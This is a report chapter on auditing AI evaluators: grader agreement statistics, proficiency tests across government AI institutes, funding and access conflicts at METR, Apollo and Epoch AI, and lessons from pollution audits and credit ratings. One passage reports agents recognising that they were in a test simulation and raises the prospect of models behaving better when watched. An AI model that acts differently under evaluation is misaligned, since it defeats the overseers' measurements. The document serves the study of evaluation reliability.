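Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the agreement could come from chance. The human marks 88 percent of answers safe and the automated grader 92 percent. If they did so at random, they would agree on (0.88 × 0.92) + (0.12 × 0.08) = 82 percent. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

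kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.34 (without rounding the 82 percent)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.34 is poor. If each grader had marked half the answers unsafe, the same 88 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

Kappa doesn't show who is wrong or in which direction, so the reviewer has to look at the table. Here the automated grader passed 8 of the 12 answers that the human considered unsafe. There were 8 disagreements in this direction and 4 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance (the exact test gives p = 0.39). A reviewer would need a larger sample to tell whether the grader is too lenient.

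To detect drift, the evaluator can keep the 100 answers and have its current graders mark them again every six months. It should use the same answers each time, because kappa also changes when unsafe answers become more or less common. If the automated grader's old and new marks differ, its developer may have updated the model behind it. The evaluator also has to check whether its human graders have started marking differently.

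Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel studied 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Food Safety Inspection Scheduling Can Positively Impact Foodborne Illness Rates* (2018). In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, they found that inspectors cited more violations if the last place they had visited had complied poorly or had got worse. Deterioration at the last place had a stronger effect than improvement. Inspectors cited fewer violations when they had already spent more of the day on inspections, and when a visit threatened to make them finish late.

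An earlier version of the study found that citations fell by 3.2 percent with each additional inspection in a day, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. If an agency raised the workload from four inspections a day to six, its inspectors would cite about 3 percent fewer violations per visit, even if the rules and the cleanliness of the kitchens stayed the same.

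Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would detect 11 percent more violations if the agency removed the effects of the daily schedule and doubled the effect of the previous visit. Doubling that effect is an odd goal, since it would make inspectors more suspicious because of what they saw somewhere else. It would be fairer to make them equally careful everywhere. The estimate also comes from ordinary inspections rather than an experiment, so some of the pattern may reflect which kitchens inspectors visit late in the day.

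Human graders of AI transcripts probably mark inconsistently over time, so an evaluator comparing old and new answers should shuffle them together and hide their dates. If graders mark all the old answers in the morning and the new ones in the afternoon, the new model may look safer only because the graders are tired.

### Proficiency tests

In a proficiency test, several evaluators measure the same item, which can reveal a constant error that comparisons with an evaluator's own past can't. Chemical laboratories use these tests routinely, and the international standard for the statistical methods used in them, ISO (2022), also covers inspection bodies and individuals.

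The organiser gives each participant a score:

z = (result − assigned value) / allowed spread

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer. The allowed spread is the standard deviation the organiser considers acceptable for the purpose. A z-score above 2 or below −2 is conventionally a reason to investigate, and one above 3 or below −3 usually requires correction. For example, if the assigned value is 60 percent and the allowed spread is 4 points, an evaluator that reports 69 percent has a z-score of 2.25 and should look for a cause. An evaluator that reports 74 percent has a z-score of 3.5 and very likely has a problem.

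An evaluator can also get a z beyond 2 by chance. If ten good evaluators take part and their results vary by exactly the allowed spread, there is about a 37 percent chance that at least one will get a z beyond 2. The chance of a z beyond 3 is only about one in 370 for each evaluator.

Organisers should set the allowed spread before they see the results. If they calculate it from the results, very inconsistent evaluators will widen the spread enough that their own results look acceptable. Organisers also have to decide where the assigned value comes from. A chemist can mix a sample with a known amount of lead, but nobody knows a model's true ability to commit fraud. The organiser may have to use the median of the participants' results, which will be wrong if most of the participants are wrong.

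Evaluators who know they are being tested may take extra care or compare notes before they reply. An organiser could prevent both by including an archived model, under a new name, in an evaluator's ordinary work, but the evaluator's management would have to agree beforehand.

### When AI institutes tested the same models

Government AI institutes have run three joint exercises that come close to proficiency tests, although nobody scored the participants. They ran them through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

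In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the network was then called, reported scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, of 96.4 percent for the United States, 94.8 for Britain and 89.9 for Singapore. Singapore's z-score would have been about −2.5 if the median were the assigned value and the allowed spread were 2 percentage points.

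The three teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to the limit on answer length and to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text. After the correction, Singapore measured 96.2 percent accuracy. The fault had raised the model's apparent error rate from 4 percent to 10 percent.

The teams' scores differed even more on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer. The United States got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. The teams had deliberately used different prompts. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step and gave it more detailed instructions, while the other two did neither. Because both changed at once, the scores can't show which mattered more. Singapore's prompt also included four examples, while Britain's had none.

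The second exercise covered two models in ten languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) compared an automated grader with human graders. The two kinds of grader disagreed on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 6.7 percent in Korean. Most often, the model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the automated grader had accepted the answer because of the warning.

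The human graders weren't perfectly consistent either. Some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few people to check the marks. Even so, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80 percent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote. Up to a fifth may still come from subjective marking.

A task can also change meaning when it is used in another country. The Canadian institute marked the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but it could not test this under Canadian law because the copyright had expired there in 2016.

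Seah and colleagues describe the third exercise, which tested agents. Every member except the United States took part. One half, led by Singapore, covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information and used two automated graders. The first grader's verdicts differed from those of the human graders in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the second's differed in 23 to 41 percent. These rates are very high because the agents passed only about 35 percent of the tasks, so marking every task as a fail would have differed from the human verdicts only about 35 percent of the time.

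The South Korean institute found that larger models were generally safer than smaller ones, but one large model did worse than its smaller version on the fraud tasks. The institute could not tell whether the larger model was really less safe or the automated grader had mislabelled its answers. Human graders could have settled this by marking a sample of answers from both models.

The other half, led by Britain, covered hacking. The British, Australian and EU teams changed one part of the procedure at a time, as a reviewer looking for drift would. Most changes had surprisingly little effect on success rates:

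| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Different prompts | No significant effect |
| Removing one tool | No significant effect in the main analysis, though rates dropped slightly |
| Doubling the limit on text processed, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens | Almost none |
| More randomness in the model's choice of words | Lower for one model, little change for the other |

The result for randomness may reflect two other settings that were not being tested. These settings limited unusual words in Model F, which remained stable, but Model E did not have them. The report's summary of key findings also mistakenly says that Model F declined, while its analysis says that Model E did.

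The way a model completes tasks can change greatly without a clear change in its success rate. When the teams removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents worked around the loss, for instance by running Python from the command line. On one set of exercises, Model E then used 13 times as much text and Model F 120 times as much. An evaluator that lost a tool by accident might not notice from success rates alone, so it should also track cost and the amount of text used.

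The teams also found faults in the exercises themselves. One prompt told the agent to use a file called encrypt.txt, but the file was named encrypt.py, and this mismatch alone caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files, in 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's. Some of those attempts might have failed anyway.

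The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that, between the first exercise and the second, the network learned to agree on prompts before testing hacking skills, which saved time afterwards. Agreeing beforehand is sensible if the aim is one good result, but the first exercise was informative because the teams had done things differently. If all three had used Singapore's software, they would probably have agreed on about 90 percent and never looked for the fault.

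### When the comparison stops working

Evaluators can agree and all be wrong. Everyone who runs the exercise with the misnamed file will underestimate the models in the same way, and two automated graders that both rely on warnings will have a high kappa. To find shared mistakes, somebody has to plant cases with known answers or have people examine the tasks one by one.

A reference set also becomes less useful if its tasks leak. An archived model can't learn from a leak that happened after its training, so its old score remains valid. But newer models and the grading model may have seen the answers. Staff can cause a similar problem without any leak if they keep adjusting the procedure until it does well on the reference set. The evaluator should hold some tasks back and use them rarely.

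Saturation, when a model passes nearly every task, is a more immediate problem. Suppose the archived model passes 196 of the 200 tasks. Even if a better procedure let it pass all 200, the exact test would give p = 0.125, which is too high to show a change. At least six tasks have to switch, all in the same direction, for p to fall below 0.05. The network acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated when it used them.

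Tests that are too hard leave scores little room to fall. In the third exercise, both models solved only about 10 percent of the 40 tasks in Cybench, the harder set of hacking exercises. That is about four tasks on a single run, too few for the exact test to detect a fall. The evaluator should choose an archived model that passes roughly half the tasks, and add newer models and harder tasks before the old ones stop being useful.

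Even a perfect reference set shows only that the procedure still works on old models, and newer ones may behave differently. In at least seven English cases in the third exercise, agents recognised that they were in a simulation. If future models do this often and behave better as a result, an evaluator's results for new models could become meaningless even while its archived model gets the same score every month.

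### Running old and new methods in parallel

All these checks flag improvements in an evaluator's method as well as declines. Evaluators sometimes need to change their methods. METR and Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, have both revised published results after correcting theirs. When an evaluator changes its method, it can run the old and new versions side by side for a while.

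Suppose an evaluator replaces its automated grader with one that gives less weight to warnings. Both graders mark the same 200 answers from the archived model. The old grader passes 60 percent and the new one passes 54 percent. They disagree on 18 answers. The new grader fails 15 of these and passes 3. A person then reads the 18 answers without knowing which grader gave which mark, and agrees with the new grader on 16. The change is therefore mostly a correction, although both graders could be wrong about some of the other 182 answers.

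The evaluator then uses both graders on its current model. Suppose last year's model scored 62 percent with the old grader, and this year's scores 70 percent with the old grader and 65 percent with the new one. Anyone who saw only the 62 and the 65 would think models had become 3 points safer, but the improvement measured with the old grader is 8 points. The evaluator should publish both of this year's scores and mark the change of grader on its charts.

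Subtracting 5 or 6 points from all the old scores is reasonable only if the two graders differ by about the same amount on every model. The gap could easily be 6 points for one model and 15 for another if one of the models gives more warnings. In that case, the evaluator has to mark the old transcripts again with the new grader, which it can do only if it kept them.

Checking new prompts or tools costs more than checking a new grader, because the evaluator has to run the models twice. It can save money by doing this only for the archived model and one or two recent ones. If it changes methods often, it should also keep using the same archived model throughout, because errors build up when each version is linked only to the one before. If each link is uncertain by 2 points, five links together are uncertain by about 4.5 points, so testing the oldest model directly with the newest method gives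 a much better comparison.

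## Checking whether the evaluator is still independent

An evaluator can run its tests the same way every year and still become less independent. It might agree to skip a dangerous subject, or leave the worst result out of its report because the developer objected. Its results on a reference set would be the same in either case. Reviewers have to look at the evaluator's finances, contracts, drafts and staff to find this kind of decline.

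### Seven ways to gain influence

For each way that an evaluated party can gain influence, reviewers can ask for a record and compare it with last year's.

| Source of influence | What to ask for | Change that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Income by source, including free goods such as computing credits, and the fee and cost of each evaluation | One developer's share grows, or fees fall below the cost of the work |
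| Choice of evaluator | Who picked the evaluator, and which clients left and when | Clients leave after critical reports |
| Control of access | Every request for access, with dates and replies | More refusals, especially after a critical report |
| Limits on scope or time | The test plan the evaluator first proposed and the one it carried out | Dangerous subjects drop out, or there is less time per model |
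| Approval before publication | Contracts, drafts, the developer's comments, and a list of unpublished work | A new approval clause, or more findings softened without evidence |
| Job moves | Staff who joined from developers or left for them, with dates | More people leave for a developer they have just evaluated |
| Shared outlook | How long each person has worked with each developer, and an anonymous staff survey | Longer pairings and fewer disagreements |

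A developer's right to approve an evaluator's reports is a serious weakness even if it has always been in the contract, but only a new or broader right is evidence that the evaluator has become less independent. Most of these changes can also have innocent explanations. For example, an evaluator might spend less time on each model because it has automated its tests.

AI developers have several of these kinds of influence at once. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, so some people who depend on such contracts seem to share the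 concern.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make evaluators more independent comes from Gujarat, an Indian state that has required yearly environmental audits of its most polluting plants since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable, even though an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

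Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample had 473 plants, and they put about half of them, chosen at random, into the new system. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could neither choose nor dismiss its auditor.
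- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

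Near the end of the study, the researchers also back-checked some plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys), but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors had placed 73 percent of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19 percent of the back-check readings were in that range.

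Reviewers in other fields can look for the same pile-up of results just on the safe side of a limit. If a developer has promised extra precautions for any model that scores above 50 percent on a test, a long run of scores between 45 and 50 deserves a closer look. The pattern alone proves little, because a plant might really aim to stay just under the limit, though the back-checks ruled out that explanation in Gujarat.

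Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 percent.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Capping the most extreme readings reduces this estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to believe those readings were genuine.

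Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants probably cut the most because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme polluters. They had the most to lose from an honest report, so honest reports probably wouldn't have reduced pollution much if the regulator had ignored them.

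### Which of the four changes worked?

The experiment shows that the four changes together caused the improvement, because chance decided which plants got them. It can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got the first three at once and the fourth a year later. To separate the effects, the researchers would have needed some plants with only random assignment, others with only back-checks, and so on. They had too few plants for that.

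The evidence on the individual changes is weaker. When auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, the pollution they reported at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests the bonus helped, but it started for everyone at the same time, so the estimate depends on assumptions about what the auditors would have reported without it. There is also tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system after one of their clients had a back-check.

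The improvement in the study didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant was in the new system.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Back-checks do little if plants can still hire the most lenient auditor, and higher pay does little if nobody checks the work. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't show it. So a reformer who copies only the central pool for AI evaluation can't cite Gujarat as proof that it will work. The experiment also lasted only two years, and in a longer one the auditors might have learned to collude with the people checking them.

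### When the rated company pays

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead of the investors who buy them. S&P did the same in 1974, so for four years only one of the two agencies was paid by the companies it rated.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. Before 1974, Moody's ratings were higher. After S&P also began to charge issuers, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

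A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same two switches and found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults. The paper argues that a company that pays its rating agency also gives it more confidential information. If so, some of S&P's old ratings may have been too low. Both studies could be right, since payment may have made agencies more lenient and also better informed.

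Researchers could check credit ratings against defaults, which don't depend on the rating agencies' opinions. AI evaluators have no good equivalent of defaults to be checked against, because serious AI accidents are still too rare. If an evaluator's reports become more favourable after a developer starts paying it, a reviewer would have to repeat some of the evaluations to find out why.

An evaluator can also be biased when its funding comes from someone other than the company it evaluates. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) concludes that investors' preferences are likely to bias the ratings they pay for, although scrutiny from a rated company's own investors can counteract this. Similarly, an AI evaluator whose donors are very worried about AI may have a reason to exaggerate dangers. Reviewers should ask what each funder hopes to hear, even if the funder is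 a charity.

### Long acquaintance

An inspector may also find fewer problems because the place has become familiar. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) studied restaurant inspectors in Florida and found that, after adjusting for how strict each inspector is, a new inspector reports 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous one did on a second visit. They think this is probably because inspectors pay more attention the first time. An inspector could therefore miss more violations over time without befriending the owner or doing any favours. The remedy in either case is to send someone new. The NRC also sends its resident inspectors elsewhere for a week each year, though its metric doesn't show whether this helps.

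Reviewers can look for this effect whenever an evaluator puts a new person in charge of testing a developer's models, but they can learn very little from one handover. If the old leader found 20 problems and the new one finds 23, the increase is 15 percent, but a count of 20 typically varies by four or five by chance. Over 50 handovers, an increase from 1,000 problems to 1,150 would be hard to explain by chance. Few AI evaluators have had that many handovers, so an evaluator could instead have a newcomer and a veteran test the same model separately and see who finds more problems.

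Familiarity will become a bigger problem if evaluators move into developers' offices. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that meaningful external testing requires "embedded" evaluators with the same access as employees. It argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the July hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is a strong argument for better access, but embedded evaluators would be in much the same position as the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse, who saw rust and boric acid for years without recognising how serious they were. Evaluators who embed staff should rotate them and have someone outside repeat part of the work.

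### Do results depend on who pays?

Reviewers might also compare an evaluator's results for different payers. Suppose it reports serious problems in 12 of 40 evaluations paid for by governments and charities, and in 4 of 40 paid for by developers. The rates are 30 and 10 percent, a difference of 20 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 40 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 40) = 0.087, or about 8.7 points

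The 95 percent range is roughly the difference plus or minus two standard errors, or 3 to 37 points. By Fisher's exact test, if the 16 evaluations with serious problems fell at random among the 80, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would happen about 5 percent of the time. The difference is probably real, but it could be small.

The difference may have nothing to do with leniency. Suppose 45 percent of new flagship models have a serious problem, compared with 5 percent of minor updates. Governments and charities pay for tests of 25 flagship models and 15 updates, while developers pay for 5 flagship models and 35 updates. An evaluator that treats everyone equally will then find

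- (25 × 0.45) + (15 × 0.05) = 12 serious problems for governments and charities
- (5 × 0.45) + (35 × 0.05) = 4 serious problems for developers

Selection can also hide a bias. If developers paid mostly for tests of their riskiest models, a lenient evaluator might report the same rate for both groups. Reviewers should therefore compare flagship models with flagship models, and updates with updates. Better still, they could remove the payer's name from a sample of transcripts and have someone else re-mark them.

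Real evaluators' work can be just as hard to compare. METR's *Featured Research* page lists 22 risk assessments, 19 labeled "Partnership" and three labeled "No company involvement". All three cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen. If their results differed from the others, nobody could tell whether company involvement or the models themselves caused the difference.

Ten reports a year are too few for this comparison. Suppose developers pay for five and others pay for five, and the true rates are still 10 and 30 percent. The evaluator will find about two serious problems a year in total, and the difference between the two rates will be uncertain by about 48 percentage points in either direction. Fisher's test would give a p-value below 0.05 only if the split were at least as extreme as four problems to none, which would happen in about one year in 50. To have an 80 percent chance of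 detecting the difference, a reviewer would need more than 60 reports of each kind, or over 12 years of work. By then, the evaluator would probably have replaced its tests and much of its staff.

### Comparing drafts with published reports

An evaluator that writes only ten reports a year may still make hundreds of changes to them, and reviewers can learn more from the changes than from the reports. They should collect every draft the developer saw, the developer's comments and the final text. For each change, they should record who asked for it, what evidence came with the request, and whether the finding became milder or more serious. Someone who doesn't know which version came first can judge how serious each one sounds.

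Suppose developers' comments led to 40 changes last year: 25 corrected facts or removed security details, 13 made a finding milder and two made one more serious. Developers rarely complain that a finding is too mild, so the 13 to 2 split doesn't prove that the evaluator is weak. The reviewer should check how often the evaluator had good evidence for making a finding milder. If it did in 11 of 13 cases last year but only 4 of 13 this year, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.015), and the evaluator is probably giving in more easily.

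Many changes between drafts are improvements. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work, it asked for more evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. A rule against showing drafts to developers would have prevented some of these improvements.

Drafts can fail to show a company's influence over a report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models. According to METR's announcement, reposted by Backlist as *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, explicitly for notice and not approval, and made minor edits in response.

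METR is unusually frank about how its need for good relationships with the companies affected the project's design and some of its judgment calls, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. It removed some interesting details without marking where it had done so, and in some cases it refrained from making an unflattering claim. These omissions may all have been reasonable, but a reviewer who compared only the last draft with the published report would probably miss them. The reviewer would also need METR's private reports to each company and its staff's notes, and should ask staff what they decided not to write.

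METR also offered the companies a "silent exit option", presumably a way to leave without publicity. Reviewers should ask every evaluator that offers such an option for a list of the companies that started and those that finished. If the companies with the worst results tend to leave, the published reports will look too good.

### How AI evaluators are funded

METR is funded by donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses significant amounts of free model access from them. It has become more independent in one respect, because it can no longer accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It was previously open to them, Barnes wrote in an undated post in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half of METR's funding.

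The free access is still a form of financial support. A reviewer could estimate what it would cost at normal prices and add that to the donations. If METR would have to cancel half its research without one company's free access, that company would have considerable influence even if it had never given METR any money.

METR's other funders include UK AISI, and METR has a small contract to advise the EU AI Office, so both organisations would have a conflict of interest if they reviewed METR. A reviewer may also need special permission to see the relevant records. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to closely restricted. The policy covers METR's funding and its relationships with developers.

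Apollo Research has become more commercial. It began under a non-profit sponsor and received grants, including $2,178,700 from Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research General Support*). In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission as well as shareholders (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors and set up a separate team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, though philanthropy still pays for some of its research.

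Apollo's stated reason is that a non-profit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. But its product team is prioritizing companies that lead in developing or using AI agents, so Apollo may sell tools to a developer whose models it also evaluates. To limit such pressures, it has reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. That director can object but can't outvote the other two. Reviewers should ask for lists of Apollo's product customers and the developers it evaluates, compare them, and check whether the evaluation staff own shares or earn bonuses that depend on sales.

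### FrontierMath

Epoch AI did not at first disclose that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems for AI models that more than 60 mathematicians helped to write. Epoch AI published the benchmark in November 2024, but the public learned about the funding only on 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had achieved a record score, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI's support, and many of the contractors who worked on the problems didn't know about it, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

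Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

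The contract gave OpenAI, whose model was tested, influence through payment, access to the answers and control over disclosure. A reviewer could have seen all three by reading the contract in November, without running any tests. None of this shows that OpenAI cheated or that its score was wrong.

Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with its contributors, especially since the contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. It promised that in future it would disclose funding and access terms from the start. Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists donations of $70,000 or more.

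The 50 problems with secret solutions were a good idea, but they offered limited protection. OpenAI would still get the problems themselves and could pay mathematicians to solve them. The set is also small. If a model solved about 25 percent of the problems overall, its scores on the 50 and on the other 250 could easily differ by 13 percentage points through chance, so the comparison would reveal only a large advantage. (Errors in the problems, which came to light later, are a separate matter.)

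### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't need developers' money, but it answers to ministers who may want AI companies to invest in their country. A minister who asks the institute to delay an embarrassing report may be acting on a company's behalf or may just want to avoid a bad headline. Only the first is independence drift, but both are worth reporting, and reviewers need the same records for each. They should ask for a log of contacts between ministers and the institute, and for the dates on which staff finished each report and the institute published it. If the gap between those dates grows from two weeks to three months, reviewers should ask for an explanation.

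Governments can also change an institute's mandate, and elected governments have every right to do so. President Trump's 2025 order telling the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens was public, so anyone could criticise it. Quiet changes are more worrying. Reviewers should compare this year's list of tests with last year's and find out who removed each missing subject and which companies had lobbied for its removal. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in 2025, but reviewers can only tell how much the work changed by comparing the lists of tests.

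Voluntary access is probably the greatest weakness of the British and American institutes, because a developer that dislikes a report can refuse to share its next model. To check for this, reviewers should list all the major models released that year and see which ones the institute tested, rather than look only at the evaluations it completed. Suppose it tested 12 of 15 major models one year and 12 of 24 the next. The institute could truthfully report that it did as much work as before, even though its coverage fell from 80 to 50 percent. For each model, reviewers should also record how many days the institute had before release, what access it asked for and what it got.

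The EU AI Office has legal powers, so it depends less on goodwill. Reviewers should check how often the Commission uses these powers, since companies may stop taking them seriously if it never does.

Staff who expect a developer to refuse a request may ask for less. After a few years, the institute could have a record without refusals because it no longer requests anything a developer would mind giving. Reviewers should therefore ask the staff, in private, what access they wanted but didn't ask for.

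## Turning findings into corrections, and how reviews fail

A review of an evaluator is useful only if the evaluator corrects the problems the reviewers find. For example, reviewers who repeat some of an AI evaluator's work might find that its automated grader accepts a third of harmful answers because those answers begin with a warning.

The evaluator first has to rate how serious a fault is. The rating should depend on how many evaluations the fault affects and whether it could have changed a conclusion that somebody relied on. A typing error in one report is minor, but a grader that has missed a third of harmful answers for a year is serious, even if nobody has been hurt. Someone outside the team that made the mistake should set the rating, since the team has a reason to call it minor.

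The first explanation for a failure often misses an earlier cause. The grader accepted the answers because its instructions were to reward warnings, and nobody noticed because staff had compared it with human markers only once, when they introduced it. New instructions will fix this grader, but the next one could go wrong in the same way unless the evaluator also compares its graders with human markers regularly.

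Each correction needs a deadline and one named person who controls the staff or money needed to make it. If a whole department is responsible, everyone can assume that someone else is working on it.

Reopening past evaluations may take more effort than any other step, but the evaluator can work out where the error matters most. If the grader catches two thirds of harmful answers, a model with a reported rate of 4 percent actually gave harmful answers about 6 percent of the time. If the limit is 5 percent, any model with a reported rate between 3.3 and 5 percent passed but was probably over the limit. The evaluator should reopen those cases first, then check a sample of the others in case the grader was worse on some models.

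It should also tell the people who relied on the affected reports, and publish the finding, its grade, the deadline and the list of affected evaluations. A published deadline lets outsiders see when the evaluator misses it. Details that would help someone misuse a model can be published later.

Finally, somebody has to test whether the correction worked. A few months later, a reviewer could give the new grader 60 harmful answers that begin with a warning. These should be answers that staff did not use to correct the grader. If the grader catches all 60, its miss rate for such answers is probably below 5 percent.

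### Closed on paper

Many organisations skip that last test and close a recommendation as soon as someone has carried it out. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, the agency's senior managers accepted all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations. By March 2004 the agency had implemented 21. GAO found that the NRC was tracking whether staff carried out the rest but had not committed to a process for assessing whether the changes worked.

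Reviews of incidents at other plants had already identified some of the problems that contributed to the failure at Davis-Besse, such as poor communication. If reviewers keep making the same recommendation, the earlier corrections probably didn't work, even if they were recorded as complete.

The NRC was stricter with the plant's owner, FirstEnergy. The agency says it reviewed 20 independent assessments of Davis-Besse and was not satisfied until 2009 that the company had dealt with the organisational problems behind the damage.

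Public lists of recommendations can have a similar weakness. The New York City Comptroller, the city's chief auditor, told the mayor that agencies had implemented about 60 percent of the recommendations issued since January 2022. But the agencies themselves provide the status updates in the Comptroller's public tracker.

Rating the progress of recommendations on a scale with more than two steps helps a little, because marking them only as open or closed hides either the progress or the gaps. In a follow-up audit, the State Comptroller rated all three of its 2023 recommendations on the city's use of AI as "partially implemented", according to Smart Cities Dive. Among other gaps, the city's technology office still had no requirements for approving AI tools.

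### The commission that missed its audits

The New York City Comptroller's reviews of the Equal Employment Practices Commission (EEPC) show how a recommendation can be closed while the problem remains. The EEPC is a small oversight body that checks whether city agencies treat staff and job applicants fairly. The city's charter requires it to audit every agency at least once every four years. The Comptroller's office is one of those agencies, so the two review each other.

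Between 2005 and 2008, the Equal Employment Practices Commission (EEPC) audited only 102 of 156 agencies, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Compliance of the Equal Employment Practices Commission* (2009). The Comptroller had raised the same concern in earlier audits. The EEPC had four auditors and said it needed six. The Comptroller recommended that the EEPC keep asking for money and audit first the agencies it had missed, and the EEPC agreed.

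The New York City Comptroller's *Follow-up Audit Report on the Compliance of the Equal Employment Practices Commission* (2011) rated both recommendations "implemented", even though it predicted that the commission would probably fail again to complete its audits on time. The commission had asked for money in letters and at hearings, but its budget fell from $766,000 to $744,000. Thirty months into the next four-year period, it had completed 40 of 140 audits and would have had to work about four times as fast to finish on time.

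The first recommendation was bad because the EEPC could follow it fully without auditing any more agencies. The 2011 report made a better one, that the EEPC finish developing shorter, questionnaire-based audits for smaller agencies.

The second recommendation had a better result. The EEPC had audited 27 of the 28 agencies in its backlog, all except the city's Law Department. Two other audits, of the Mayor's Office and the City Council, had started in October 2006 and were still listed as "in progress" in 2011, although the EEPC's director said they had been postponed. The mayor and the council appoint the EEPC's members and decide its budget. The Comptroller did not suggest that this caused the delay, and the shortage of staff may explain it. Still, anyone checking for independence drift should look at which cases an evaluator never finishes.

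In 2020, the Comptroller reported that the EEPC had missed 27 of 141 agencies between 2013 and 2016. Its plans for those years had left out 33. Its annual reports for 2015 and 2016 had also wrongly stated that it had met its target or was in a position to. The Comptroller recommended that the EEPC

- plan its audits so that it covers every agency,
- ask the Law Department when an audit counts as complete, and
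- report accurately whether it has met its target.

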